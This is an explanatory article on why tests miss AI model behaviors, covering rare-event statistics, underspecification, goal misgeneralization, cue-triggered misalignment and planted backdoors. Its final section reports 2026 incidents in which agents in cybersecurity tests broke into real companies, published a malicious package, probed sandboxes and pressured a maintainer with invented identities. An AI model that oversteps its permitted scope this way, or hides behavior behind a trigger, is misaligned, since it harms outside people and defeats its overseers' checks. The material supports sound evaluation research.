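# Unobserved Model Behaviors: Reasoning About What Tests and Deployments Never Trigger

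## What an unobserved behavior is and how tests miss it

An unobserved behavior is something an AI model would do under some condition but that nobody has yet seen it do, in testing or in use. The idea matters most for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because developers decide whether to release them based on tests that are tiny compared with later use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts typical test sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on advisers from over 30 countries, also concludes that testing before release cannot anticipate every future failure, because people use general-purpose models in too many different ways. Sometimes a condition arises that no tester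 meant to create. In September 2026, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, reported that models it had told were inside a simulation had actually had live internet access.

### A model as a rule for producing outputs

A language model takes in a list of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the list and repeats. This random drawing, called sampling, is why the same question can get different answers. Multiplying the probabilities of an output's tokens gives the probability of the whole output, so the model assigns a probability p(y | x) to each output y for each input x.

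A condition is everything the model receives when it acts: the prompt (the text or images someone submits), the earlier history, the available tools, the permissions and the state of the environment. For a chatbot, the condition may be a few lines of conversation. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line, and its condition includes the files, web pages and error messages it encounters. An evaluation is a systematic assessment of what a model does under conditions the evaluator has chosen.

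The boundary between a model and its conditions is partly a matter of convention. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) identify the model with the scoring function alone. They count everything around it as background, including the program that cuts text into tokens, the sampling settings, the instructions a company inserts before the user's first message, and the filters on inputs and outputs. On this view, a company that rewrites its hidden instructions has the same model under a new condition, and test results from the old instructions may not carry over.

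### Dispositions and capabilities

A glass is fragile even if nobody ever strikes it. Philosophers call properties like fragility, which an object can have without ever showing them, dispositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) sets out the simplest account, the simple conditional analysis: an object is disposed to do M when C if and only if it would do M if C were the case. For a model, a disposition is what it tends to do under a given condition, whether or not that condition ever occurs. Because a model's outputs are sampled, this tendency is a matter of degree. One model might reveal a confidential file in 2% of the sessions in which a user claims to be an administrator, and another in 60%.

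The simple analysis has well-known counterexamples. A fragile glass wrapped in packing material would not break if struck; philosophers say that the packing masks its fragility. A "fink" changes the object itself at the critical moment, as when a device senses that a conductor is about to touch a dead wire and makes the wire live. Schlosser says in *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised* that such cases are the main reason most philosophers reject the analysis, and that David Lewis's reformed version handles finks but not masks. Finks are a smaller worry for language models, because answering a prompt normally leaves the model's parameters (the numbers set in training) unchanged. Masks, such as content filters, are common.

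Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen defend the simple analysis by describing the trigger more fully. They argue that the wrapped glass is disposed to break when struck without its packing, not whenever it is struck. Critics reply that fragility belongs to the glass and cannot depend on the wrapping. Whoever is right about glass, the fuller description is more useful for testing, because it requires the tester to state the condition under which a result holds. If a model has a clean record behind a filter, that record applies only with the filter in place. It does not show how the model would behave if someone obtained the parameters and ran them without the filter.

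A capability is what a model can do when someone prompts, equips or trains it well enough. Under Harding and Sharadin's more precise definition, a model can do something if there are background conditions under which it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". "Tries" does not imply an inner will. Their behavioral test counts an output as an attempt at addition if it changes when the numbers change and stays the same when only the wording does. A model instructed to output 57 for every question gets 23 + 34 right, but it would also output 57 for 24 + 34, so its success is no evidence that it can add. The reliability requirement excludes luck, such as that of a program that picks every token at random and so has a minute chance of writing any given text.

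Other definitions replace the philosophical condition with a numerical threshold, which is easier to measure. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) requires the probability of success on a task, within a fixed computing budget, to exceed a threshold. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) requires average performance over a distribution of queries and prompts to exceed one. The second approach makes the choice of prompts part of the definition, so a model could count as having a capability under one evaluator's prompts but not under another's.

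A disposition claim is about what a model does under a specific condition, so a tester who can set up that condition can measure how often the behavior follows. A capability claim is that the model can succeed under some suitable condition. One convincing demonstration can establish it, but a failed test shows only that the model did not succeed under the conditions tried.

Researchers who measure dispositions often use the word "propensity". Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, explain why such tendencies need their own scale. More of a capability never lowers success, but a tendency can be too weak or too strong. Offered $10 for certain, $30 with a 50% chance or $500 with a 1% chance, a model that aims for the highest expected value takes the middle option, worth $15 on average. An overcautious model takes the $10 and a reckless one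 the long shot. The researchers therefore describe success as

P(success) ∝ σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)),

where θ is the strength of the tendency, l and u are the limits between which the task goes well, a sets how sharply success falls off outside them, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. Removing the upper limit gives back the usual curve for a capability. In their experiments, capability and propensity scores together predicted performance better than either did separately.

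A single score θ combines many dispositions into one number, so it provides little information about which features of a situation trigger a behavior. *Propensity Inference* (2026) studies this directly by independently varying 12 features of the surroundings across 11 artificial environments, each of which gave models an opportunity to take actions that people would disapprove of. It treats behavior as dependent on the condition, as risk calculations also do.

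### From conditional rates to a marginal rate

Fix one behavior, say running a command that the user has not authorized. Its conditional rate r(x) is how often it occurs once condition x holds. When x is a single fixed input, Jones and colleagues call this the elicitation probability, and the direct way to estimate it is to sample many outputs to the same query and count. The marginal rate R weights each condition by how common it is:

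R = Σ D(x) · r(x), with the sum running over all conditions x.

D(x) is the frequency of condition x, either in testing (the test distribution) or in real use (the deployment distribution). The conditional rates are properties of the model, but D(x) depends on the people who write the tests or use the product. The same model can therefore have a marginal rate near zero in testing and a much higher one in deployment.

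*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) works out single terms of such a sum. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of the self-harm requests in one benchmark. In WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, about 5 in 10,000 queries are self-harm requests. Multiplying that prevalence by the 2.2% of requests the model did not refuse gives roughly one answered self-harm request per 100,000 queries. This estimate assumes that the model refuses real requests at the same rate as the benchmark's. But "self-harm requests" is a category that covers many conditions, so the conditional rate can differ if real users phrase their requests differently from the benchmark's writers.

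### Four reasons a behavior goes unseen

The support of a distribution is the set of conditions that have a probability above zero. A test can miss a behavior because the condition it depends on is within the test's support but comes up too rarely, or because that condition is outside the support. Something may also cut off or block the outcome before anyone can record it. Or the condition may hold, but the elicitation, meaning the effort to bring the behavior out, may be too weak.

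Rarity is the easiest of these to calculate. Suppose an agent gets stuck on a task and then finds a working administrator password in 1 of 100,000 sessions. Suppose also that it uses the password without permission half the time this happens, and never misbehaves otherwise. It then misbehaves in 0.00001 × 0.5 of all sessions, or 5 in a million. A test of n sessions drawn independently from real use has a probability of 1 − (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ of including the situation at least once, and a probability of 1 − (1 − 0.000005)ⁿ of showing a failure. For 10,000 sessions, these are about 9.5% and 4.9%. The developer would therefore see no failures in about 95% of such tests, although a billion sessions of real use would produce about 5,000.

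| Sessions in the test | Chance that a representative test includes the condition | Chance that it shows a failure | Chance of a failure if testers never create the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 4.9% | 0 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 39% | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 99.3% | 0 |

Large developers run tests of the size in the bottom row. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that replays past conversations with a new model. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviors rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, which is the rate in the password example if each session is one message. OpenAI also says that a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a million-sample run. By the calculation above, the chance that it would appear at least once is 9.5%.

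A behavior can also be rare because the model seldom produces it under any conditions. A model that misbehaves 5 times in a million under ordinary conditions has the same marginal rate as the agent with the password. Jones and colleagues found that many queries behave somewhat like this: the model refuses almost every time, but enough repeated sampling sometimes produces usable instructions. If a tester thinks of the password, ten sessions with a planted password have a 99.9% chance of showing at least one failure. Those sessions measure the failure rate when a password is present, and the tester still has to find out how often real agents encounter one. A tester can't run a similar experiment when the output is uniformly rare, because there is no triggering condition to plant.

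Running more test sessions can't reveal a behavior whose triggering condition never occurs in the test distribution. If no test machine ever contains a password, a billion clean sessions are compatible with any rate of the behavior on machines that do. Jones and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, which lets them study scale alone. In practice the distributions differ, sometimes by design. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the paper behind OpenAI's replay method, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues drew their main sample from ChatGPT traffic but excluded enterprise customers, temporary chats and any conversation with a file attachment. They say their estimates best represent the traffic that remained. A failure that only an attached file triggers could not appear in that sample.

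Hand-built tests leave wider gaps of this kind. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 81% evaluate only risks their designers defined in advance, and two look for entirely unforeseen ones. The conditions that tests miss can also be ordinary. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which putting a harmful request into the past tense was enough to get around a model's safety training.

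Sometimes the condition does arise in a test, but the outcome is never recorded. The agent finds the password, for example, but the session hits its time limit a few steps before the agent would have used it. Such a session shows only that no failure had happened by then. A content filter can also stop the output. Harding and Sharadin discuss a perfect filter and conclude that the combined system lacks the harmful ability while the model inside keeps it, masked as packing masks a glass's fragility. Similarly, when a human reviewer refuses an agent permission to act, nobody learns what the action would have led to. The behavior can also be in the record without anyone noticing it. Williams and colleagues note that their own method, representative sampling, turns the problem of coverage into one of sample size and auditing, and that a large sample is of little use if the audit overlooks the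 misbehavior in it.

Weak elicitation mainly concerns capabilities: the model receives a task and fails, although it could have succeeded with more help. Harding and Sharadin separate the task from the prompting strategy that turns it into an input, and they point out how much the strategy matters. Including worked examples or asking for step-by-step reasoning raises performance on many tasks, and changing how the text was split into tokens raised it on one set of abstract puzzles. The Master Key Hypothesis similarly distinguishes *latent* capabilities, which prompting or adjustments to the model's internal activity can bring out, from *absent* ones, which need further training. A low score alone doesn't show whether a capability is latent or absent, and a model may also underperform because it recognizes the test.

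Testers have good reason to distinguish weak elicitation from missing support, even though a better prompt is technically a new condition and weak elicitation could therefore count as a special case. An estimate of a marginal rate needs conditions in their real proportions, and an unusually skillful prompt would distort it. But one skillful prompt is enough to show that a capability exists, so a tester with that goal should look for the best prompt available.

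When a behavior is rare, evaluators can calculate a statistical bound from failure-free tests, extrapolate from the worst cases observed, or use importance sampling, which samples from a source that produces the rare event more often and then reweights the results. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports using importance sampling to estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Replaying real conversations and searching openly for new failures widen the range of conditions that tests can produce. When outcomes are missing from the record, survival analysis handles tests that ended early, and partial identification gives the range of rates compatible with whatever a filter or reviewer held back. Stronger prompts, better tools and additional training address weak elicitation.

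## Why tested behavior leaves untested behavior undetermined

For any finite set of tests, there are possible models that behave the same on every test but differently elsewhere. Test results alone therefore can't determine what a model would do under an untested condition. Predicting that behavior requires an assumption connecting the tested cases to the untested ones.

Suppose a company tests an agent that handles refund claims. The company hopes the agent follows Rule A: pay claims of up to $100 and pass larger ones to a human. Rule B is the same, except that the agent also pays any claim from an account more than ten years old. No account in the test is that old.

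| Claim | Age of account | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | 1 year | Pays | Pays |
| $90 | 6 years | Pays | Pays |
| $150 | 3 years | Asks a human | Asks a human |
| $900 | 8 years | Asks a human | Asks a human |
| $900 (untested) | 12 years | Asks a human | Pays |

A thousand more tests on younger accounts would not separate the two rules. Testing one large claim from a 12-year-old account would separate them, but it would not exclude a Rule C that makes its exception for claims filed on February 29. Most testers would dismiss Rule C because they think no model would learn it. They may well be right, but they would be relying on their beliefs about training rather than on the test results.

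The number of rival rules grows very quickly with the number of untested inputs. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) studies rules that give a yes-or-no answer to each of 128 possible inputs. Once the answers to 64 inputs are known, 2⁶⁴ (about 2 × 10¹⁹) rules still fit. A learner that picks one of them at random does no better than chance on the other 64 inputs.

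Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, formalizes this problem for language models that can pick up on signs of being tested. Passing a finite set of tests shows only that a model belongs to a class whose members all behave identically under those tests but may behave differently elsewhere. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) point out, in a discussion of hidden causes in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, that more data of the same kind does not remove this sort of ambiguity. Removing it requires a justified restriction on the possible explanations or a new kind of evidence. Tests can still find failures and measure behavior within the range they cover.

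### Equally accurate models that diverge

Training has the same problem as testing because it also relies on a finite set of examples. Many different rules can fit those examples equally well, so something other than the examples has to determine which one the model learns. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on new data from the same source.

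In their main experiment, the researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on a large collection of labeled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. Their accuracy on ordinary test photographs was almost identical. The researchers then tested the copies on photographs degraded in various ways.

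| Test photographs | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The drop in accuracy is unsurprising because the copies had not trained for these conditions, but how much accuracy varied between copies is evidence of underspecification. If the training data had determined how a model handles pixelated images, all 50 copies would have handled them about equally well. A tester also could not have picked out the more robust copies in advance, because accuracy on ordinary photographs was at best weakly related to accuracy on degraded ones.

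The same thing happened with ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease, which differed only in the random starting point of their final training stage. D'Amour and colleagues compared how closely the predicted probabilities of two of these models matched the true frequency of disease. The results were nearly the same for both models on the four camera types used in training but clearly different on a fifth.

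### A learned goal that matches the intended one only in training

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. It may learn to pursue a proxy, an unintended goal that earned the same reward in training. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization if the program stays competent in a new setting but pursues the proxy there.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an example in CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and is rewarded only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right, so moving right and getting the coin earned exactly the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged obstacles skillfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

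The coin count alone would have been a misleading measure of success here, because an agent running to the right often hits the coin by accident. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent collected the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's greater skill at staying alive.

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Its training had not established whether the goal was defined by color or shape, because the target had been both yellow and a line.

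More varied training often helps. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coin over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) explains why a small amount of variety in training may not be enough to rule out an agent that follows a proxy instead of the goal. Let α be the share of training levels in which the goal and the proxy call for different actions, and let scores run from 0 to 1. An agent that follows the proxy loses at most 1 on these levels and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most α. Training that stops within ε of the best possible score can therefore produce such an agent whenever α ≤ ε. In two of the paper's three maze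 games, standard training kept producing proxy-followers until α reached about 10%, while in the third, 1% was enough to prevent them.

The proposed remedy is to concentrate training on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable score. In one game, this produced an agent that pursued the intended goal at α = 1%, where standard training failed. The method can't concentrate on levels that never come up, so it needs a way to generate them.

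For some questions, developers can't create a case that would distinguish an honest model from one that only tells them what they would accept. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that answers questions about weather reports. Its developers can check its answers about temperature and rainfall, but they have no measurements of sunshine. Correct feedback on the checkable questions is equally consistent with a model that reports its own best estimate and one that gives whatever answer the developers would accept. The paper proves that no training strategy based only on feedback about behavior can be certain to produce the honest model, even if all the feedback is correct. The theorem does not establish how likely training is to produce the other model.

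### Behavior tied to a cue

A model can also learn to do something only when its input has a particular feature. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi, et al., 2026) traces many of these behaviors to how developers assemble training data from separate collections, each meant to teach one behavior. If the examples in one collection happen to be phrased similarly, the model may learn to respond to the phrasing. Asked "Is 5+8=13?", Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13.

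The team built an automated search for misplaced behavior of this kind. Of the 75 prompts it returned for each model, 52% drew unwarranted contradictions from Haiku 4.5, 23% from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and 9% from Claude Opus 4.5. Ordinary users would see such failures far less often, because the search was designed to find them. The researchers also reworded each of the top prompts 20 times and sampled 100 answers to each version. The failure rates fell only slightly, so the failures did not depend on one exact wording.

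*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest recent evidence that serious misbehavior can stay hidden until a cue triggers it. Earlier work showed that fine-tuning a model (training it further on a small dataset) on one narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave broadly. Dubiński and colleagues tested whether common remedies remove this broad misbehavior or only hide it.

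In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were harmful, and all the harmful ones were for fish dishes. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions. But when researchers changed a prompt about being bored on a road trip to one about being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of answers were misaligned. Adding "in the maritime industry" to a question about how to make quick money raised the rate from 0% to 4.3%.

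A second experiment mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers on the standard questions stayed below 0.4%, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mix. When the same questions came with an instruction to format the answer as Python code, the rate rose to 22.3% for a model trained on 20% insecure code and 25.0% for one trained on 90%. Training on 10,000 harmless examples after the insecure code worked better than mixing, leaving a rate of 0.41% with the Python instruction and close to zero without it.

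The researchers describe their setup as small-scale and artificial, but they argue that it is still relevant to real training, where any bad examples that slip in are also mixed with many harmless ones. If so, a developer could see clean results on standard tests and have no reason to try the cue. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 mentions fishing and that 8.7% of those go wrong. Fewer than 1 in 100,000 of all conversations would then go wrong because of the cue, too few for most tests to catch.

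Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, imagines a model that checks every input for signs of the current year. It behaves exactly as its developers want until it concludes that the year is 2032, and then does something completely different. Testers would struggle to reproduce this cue even if they knew what it was. They could change the dates on some newspaper articles, but a capable model might notice other details that don't fit and infer that it is in a test. A model could conceal an ability in the same way. Hilton suggests randomizing the details that testers can't predict, such as the president's name, in the hope that some combination looks convincing. Testers could also look inside the model for the part that checks the year.

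### Triggers that someone planted

Hilton's model is hypothetical, but researchers have long studied models in which an attacker plants a cue, known as a trigger or backdoor. Mathematicians can prove what a defender can and can't detect in these models.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2022 result by Shafi Goldwasser and coauthors that limits what testing from outside can detect. They showed that, for some planted triggers, a defender who can only query the model can't feasibly find a single input on which it behaves differently from the clean version.

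Christiano and colleagues study an easier task, in which the defender has a full description of the model and must judge whether one given input is a trigger. The defender can learn the model's normal behavior from random inputs, predict the normal output for the suspicious input, and flag it if the actual output differs. A rare trigger makes normal behavior easier to learn because random inputs almost never include it. With unlimited computing power, the defense works if the trigger is rare enough relative to the complexity of the rules the model could implement. With realistic computing power, it works for rules that can be learned efficiently but, under certain cryptographic assumptions, fails for some broader classes of rules.

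Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a more encouraging result for triggers that enter a model only through the labels on its training examples. Training that teaches the model to recognize the trigger condition is also a way to learn that condition, so a defender with full access to the model and as many labeled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct the condition. The theorem does not cover triggers that enter by other routes. It also assumes the defender already has representative examples of triggering inputs, so it is of little help to a tester who has not yet seen a failure.

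### Why extrapolation often works anyway

The argument from finite tests allows for every possible rule, but training is more likely to produce some rules than others. In the experiment with 128 inputs, neural networks trained on 64 of them predicted the rest much better than chance when the true rule was simple. Mingard and colleagues attribute this to a strong built-in preference for simple rules. When they weakened the preference by changing the networks' starting parameters, the networks made more errors on simple rules. Both versions did poorly when the true rule was very complex.

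A preference for simple rules is a good reason to doubt that a refund agent has learned an exception for February 29. It gives much less protection against proxies, because a proxy can be simpler than the intended rule. "Move right" is arguably a simpler rule than "find the coin", and Langosco and colleagues expect models to learn proxies partly because proxies are often easier to learn than the intended goal.

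Language models also show regularities across training runs. *PolyPythias* (2025), a study of fifty such runs, found performance largely stable across random seeds and predictable from model size. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that differently seeded models assign to the next token. Larger models grew more alike late in training, but they agreed less reliably on infrequent tokens than on common ones. Agreement is therefore weaker in rare cases, which tests are most likely to miss. Models trained to refuse harmful requests also differ in their weaknesses across runs. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that different adversarial prompts succeed against different runs of the same recipe.

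### Four assumptions that could bridge the gap

A tester can choose from four main assumptions to make claims about untested conditions. Each assumption can hold for one behavior and fail for another.

The first is *smoothness*: similar conditions lead to similar behavior. In terms of conditional rates,

|r(x) − r(x′)| ≤ K · d(x, x′),

where d measures how far apart two conditions are and K limits how fast the rate can change. If a behavior never occurs under condition x, its rate under x′ is then at most K · d(x, x′). The persistence of Murray and colleagues' failures under rewording suggests that behavior is often smooth in this sense. A sharp cue breaks the assumption, as when replacing "road" with "fishing" took the rate from 0% to 8.7%. So does a measure of distance that doesn't match the model's own. In another of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, the researchers trained models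 to adopt a Hitler persona under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona out at substantial rates. With an instruction to be funny, some runs never showed it and others showed it 90% of the time, though they differed only in random seed.

A *common tail shape* means that the most extreme cases follow the same mathematical curve as the moderately extreme ones. When this holds, testers can fit the curve to the worst results of a small test and extend it to predict those of a large deployment. A separate cause of failure that is absent from the small test would make the prediction wrong, because the fitted curve would not reflect it. Testers can also choose the wrong curve. Hilton's team fitted a bell curve to the internal scores of small language models and found that it described typical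 values well but not the rare ones that mattered.

The *stable mixture* assumption is that different kinds of conditions occur in the same proportions in use as in testing, or that the proportions in use are known well enough to correct for the difference. This can stop being true when the world changes, even if the model doesn't. A company founded eight years ago has no accounts more than ten years old, so Rule B would do no harm until the oldest accounts passed that age. Reweighting the results can't help with conditions that the test barely contains. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) makes this precise. If each of m tests has probability ε of landing in the rare context, the expected number of tests in that context is mε. When mε is around one or lower, no method that uses only inputs and outputs can guarantee a small error. For the agent that finds a password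 in 1 of 100,000 sessions, a test of 10,000 sessions gives mε = 0.1.

The last assumption is that a *shared internal mechanism*, the same process inside the model, produces both the tested and the untested behavior. If a tester can show this, evidence about the process carries over to new conditions. Some methods rely on this to estimate failure rates from a model's internals. The assumption fails if the model has a separate branch that is active only under certain conditions, like the check for 2032. Matching behavior does not establish a shared mechanism. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) proves that two models can give identical outputs for every possible input and still have parameters that differ so that one further training step makes only one of them misbehave. Even a complete test of the current model would therefore not determine how it behaves after the next update.

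## Behaviors first revealed by accident in 2026

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, each discovered that models had attacked real organizations or people during cybersecurity tests. Nobody had planned for the conditions that led to the attacks. Once researchers had identified these conditions, they could recreate them and measure how often models misbehaved, which for one model was more than 80% of the time.

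The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an evaluator hides a piece of information, the flag, on a simulated network and asks the model to break in and retrieve it. Evaluators often switch off the filters that stop a released model from hacking, to see what the model can do without them.

### A connection left open by mistake

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own runs that might have had internet access. The company found three incidents, covering six runs, in which a Claude model had broken into a real organization's systems. The prompts had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was live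 because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, its partner for these tests.

In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident. It dated from January and was in a batch of transcripts that the first search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of testing and training and found nothing else as severe.

| Model | What happened in the exercise | What the model did |
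|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It failed to get the flag from its target, and a real company had nearly the same name | Broke into the company's systems and extracted data |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A document mentioned a software package that nobody had registered publicly | Published a malicious package under that name, which 15 outside systems installed |
| An internal research model | The target machine shut down partway through | Broke into an unrelated company's system |
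| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally cut off its own target, and the command for giving up did not work | Broke into an outside system and read someone's personal information |

Anthropic says its tests before release never included an exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no intended solution within its scope.

Those tests also gave Anthropic little reason to prefer the safer of two versions of Mythos 5. Anthropic had trained the first version partly on tasks meant to teach appropriate limits, such as impossible tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure, and the second without them. The second version scored slightly worse on alignment evaluations, which test whether a model acts as its developers intend, but the gap was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found the second version more usable, so Anthropic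 chose it.

After the incidents, Anthropic measured biased reasoning, a model's tendency to explain away evidence or rules that would keep it from completing its task. On a severity scale from 1 to 10, the chosen version averaged about 4.1, while a copy trained on a broader set of these tasks averaged about 2.8. Anthropic now says it was a mistake to leave the additional tasks out of the chosen version's training.

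### Internet access given on purpose

AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise with 122 runs across seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

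AISI had opened this internet connection so that agents could download tools. This was standard in its cybersecurity tests at the time but no longer is, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had not anticipated that agents would use the connection against people. Errors in some prompts also led agents to believe that the task had no solution within its scope. These errors can't be the whole explanation, because agents also overstepped in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

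Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took no such actions in a combined 44 runs. The nine Mythos 5 runs are not nine independent results, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Some runs may therefore have gone wrong only because an earlier one had.

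### Replaying the incidents

A single incident shows that a behavior is possible, but gives little idea of how often it would recur under the same conditions. To estimate that rate, researchers identify the combination of circumstances behind the incident, recreate it in simulation and run the model there many times.

Anthropic began with a partial version of this, called resampling. It cut an incident transcript at a key moment, let the model continue from there many times, and counted how often it went on to do harm. It also edited one detail before each batch, so it could see which details the behavior depended on.

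The internal research model had stopped its attack when it recognized a real company, and in July Anthropic cited this as grounds for cautious optimism. But in continuations resampled from the same point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so it may have stopped in the original run by chance. When Anthropic changed the instructions to let the model end a broken task without penalty, the model gave up every time within four turns of finding its target down.

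Opus 4.7 responded to signs that it lacked permission, but not to signs that its target was real. It kept acting against the real company's system in about 69% of continuations, and in 67% when a record showed that the company had existed for years. A notice on the system forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and in nearly all of those continuations the model only read from the system without altering anything. A forceful note in the user's turn cut the rate to zero.

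Anthropic resampled Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the malicious package. Stronger evidence that the internet was real raised the share of continuations in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead about 45% of the time, much as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from taking that route. A reminder of the task's limits stopped it 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing in its context, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier.

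These results are a reason to be cautious about the smoothness assumption (that similar conditions produce similar behavior). A one-line change could reduce a high rate to zero, while a change that looked just as relevant to a human reader had almost no effect.

One weakness of resampling is that the model starts partway through a transcript that may already contain harmful actions, and it may simply continue them. Anthropic therefore also built complete simulations, in which another AI model simulates the environment from the start. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of 150 runs of a capture-the-flag simulation. The newer Claude Opus 5 did so in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The 82% rate applies to this simulation, not to the misconfigured runs in which the incidents occurred.

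The behavior also appeared outside cybersecurity. Anthropic gave models coding tasks that they could not complete without probing or breaking out of a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none. The models also ranked differently than in the capture-the-flag runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross the boundary most often, in 70% of runs, although it had taken severely harmful actions in only 27% of the capture-the-flag runs.

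### Rebuilding the condition for other models

Researchers can also recreate the conditions that produced an incident and test models that weren't involved in it. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test of three OpenAI models at AISI. The scenarios combined a hard cybersecurity task, a history of failed attempts and internet access that seemed accidental. A language model wrote 100 scenarios, and the team ran each one five times, for up to 200 turns. Other AI models simulated everything the tested model interacted with, so no real system was at risk.

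Most runs began with a compaction message, the summary of earlier work that an agent receives when the full record becomes too long. Researchers can write this summary to place a model late in a failing task without running the earlier hours of work. One summary described more than 19 hours of work without progress.

The team divided each attack into stages, from researching an outsider to trying to deliver malicious code to an outside software project. GPT-6 Astra reached the last and most severe stage in 29% of samples, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6% and GPT-5.5 in none, although the team tested GPT-5.5 in fewer scenarios. Souly and colleagues also found no sign that the prompts had encouraged the attacks.

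They then added one sentence to the instructions: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." On the ten scenarios that had most often triggered the behavior in early testing, the share of samples in which GPT-6 Astra reached the most severe stage fell from 52% (26 of 50) to 8% (4 of 49). The drop is too large to be explained by chance, but the remaining rate is uncertain. Treating the samples as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 20%, and the true uncertainty is probably larger because the samples came from only ten scenarios.

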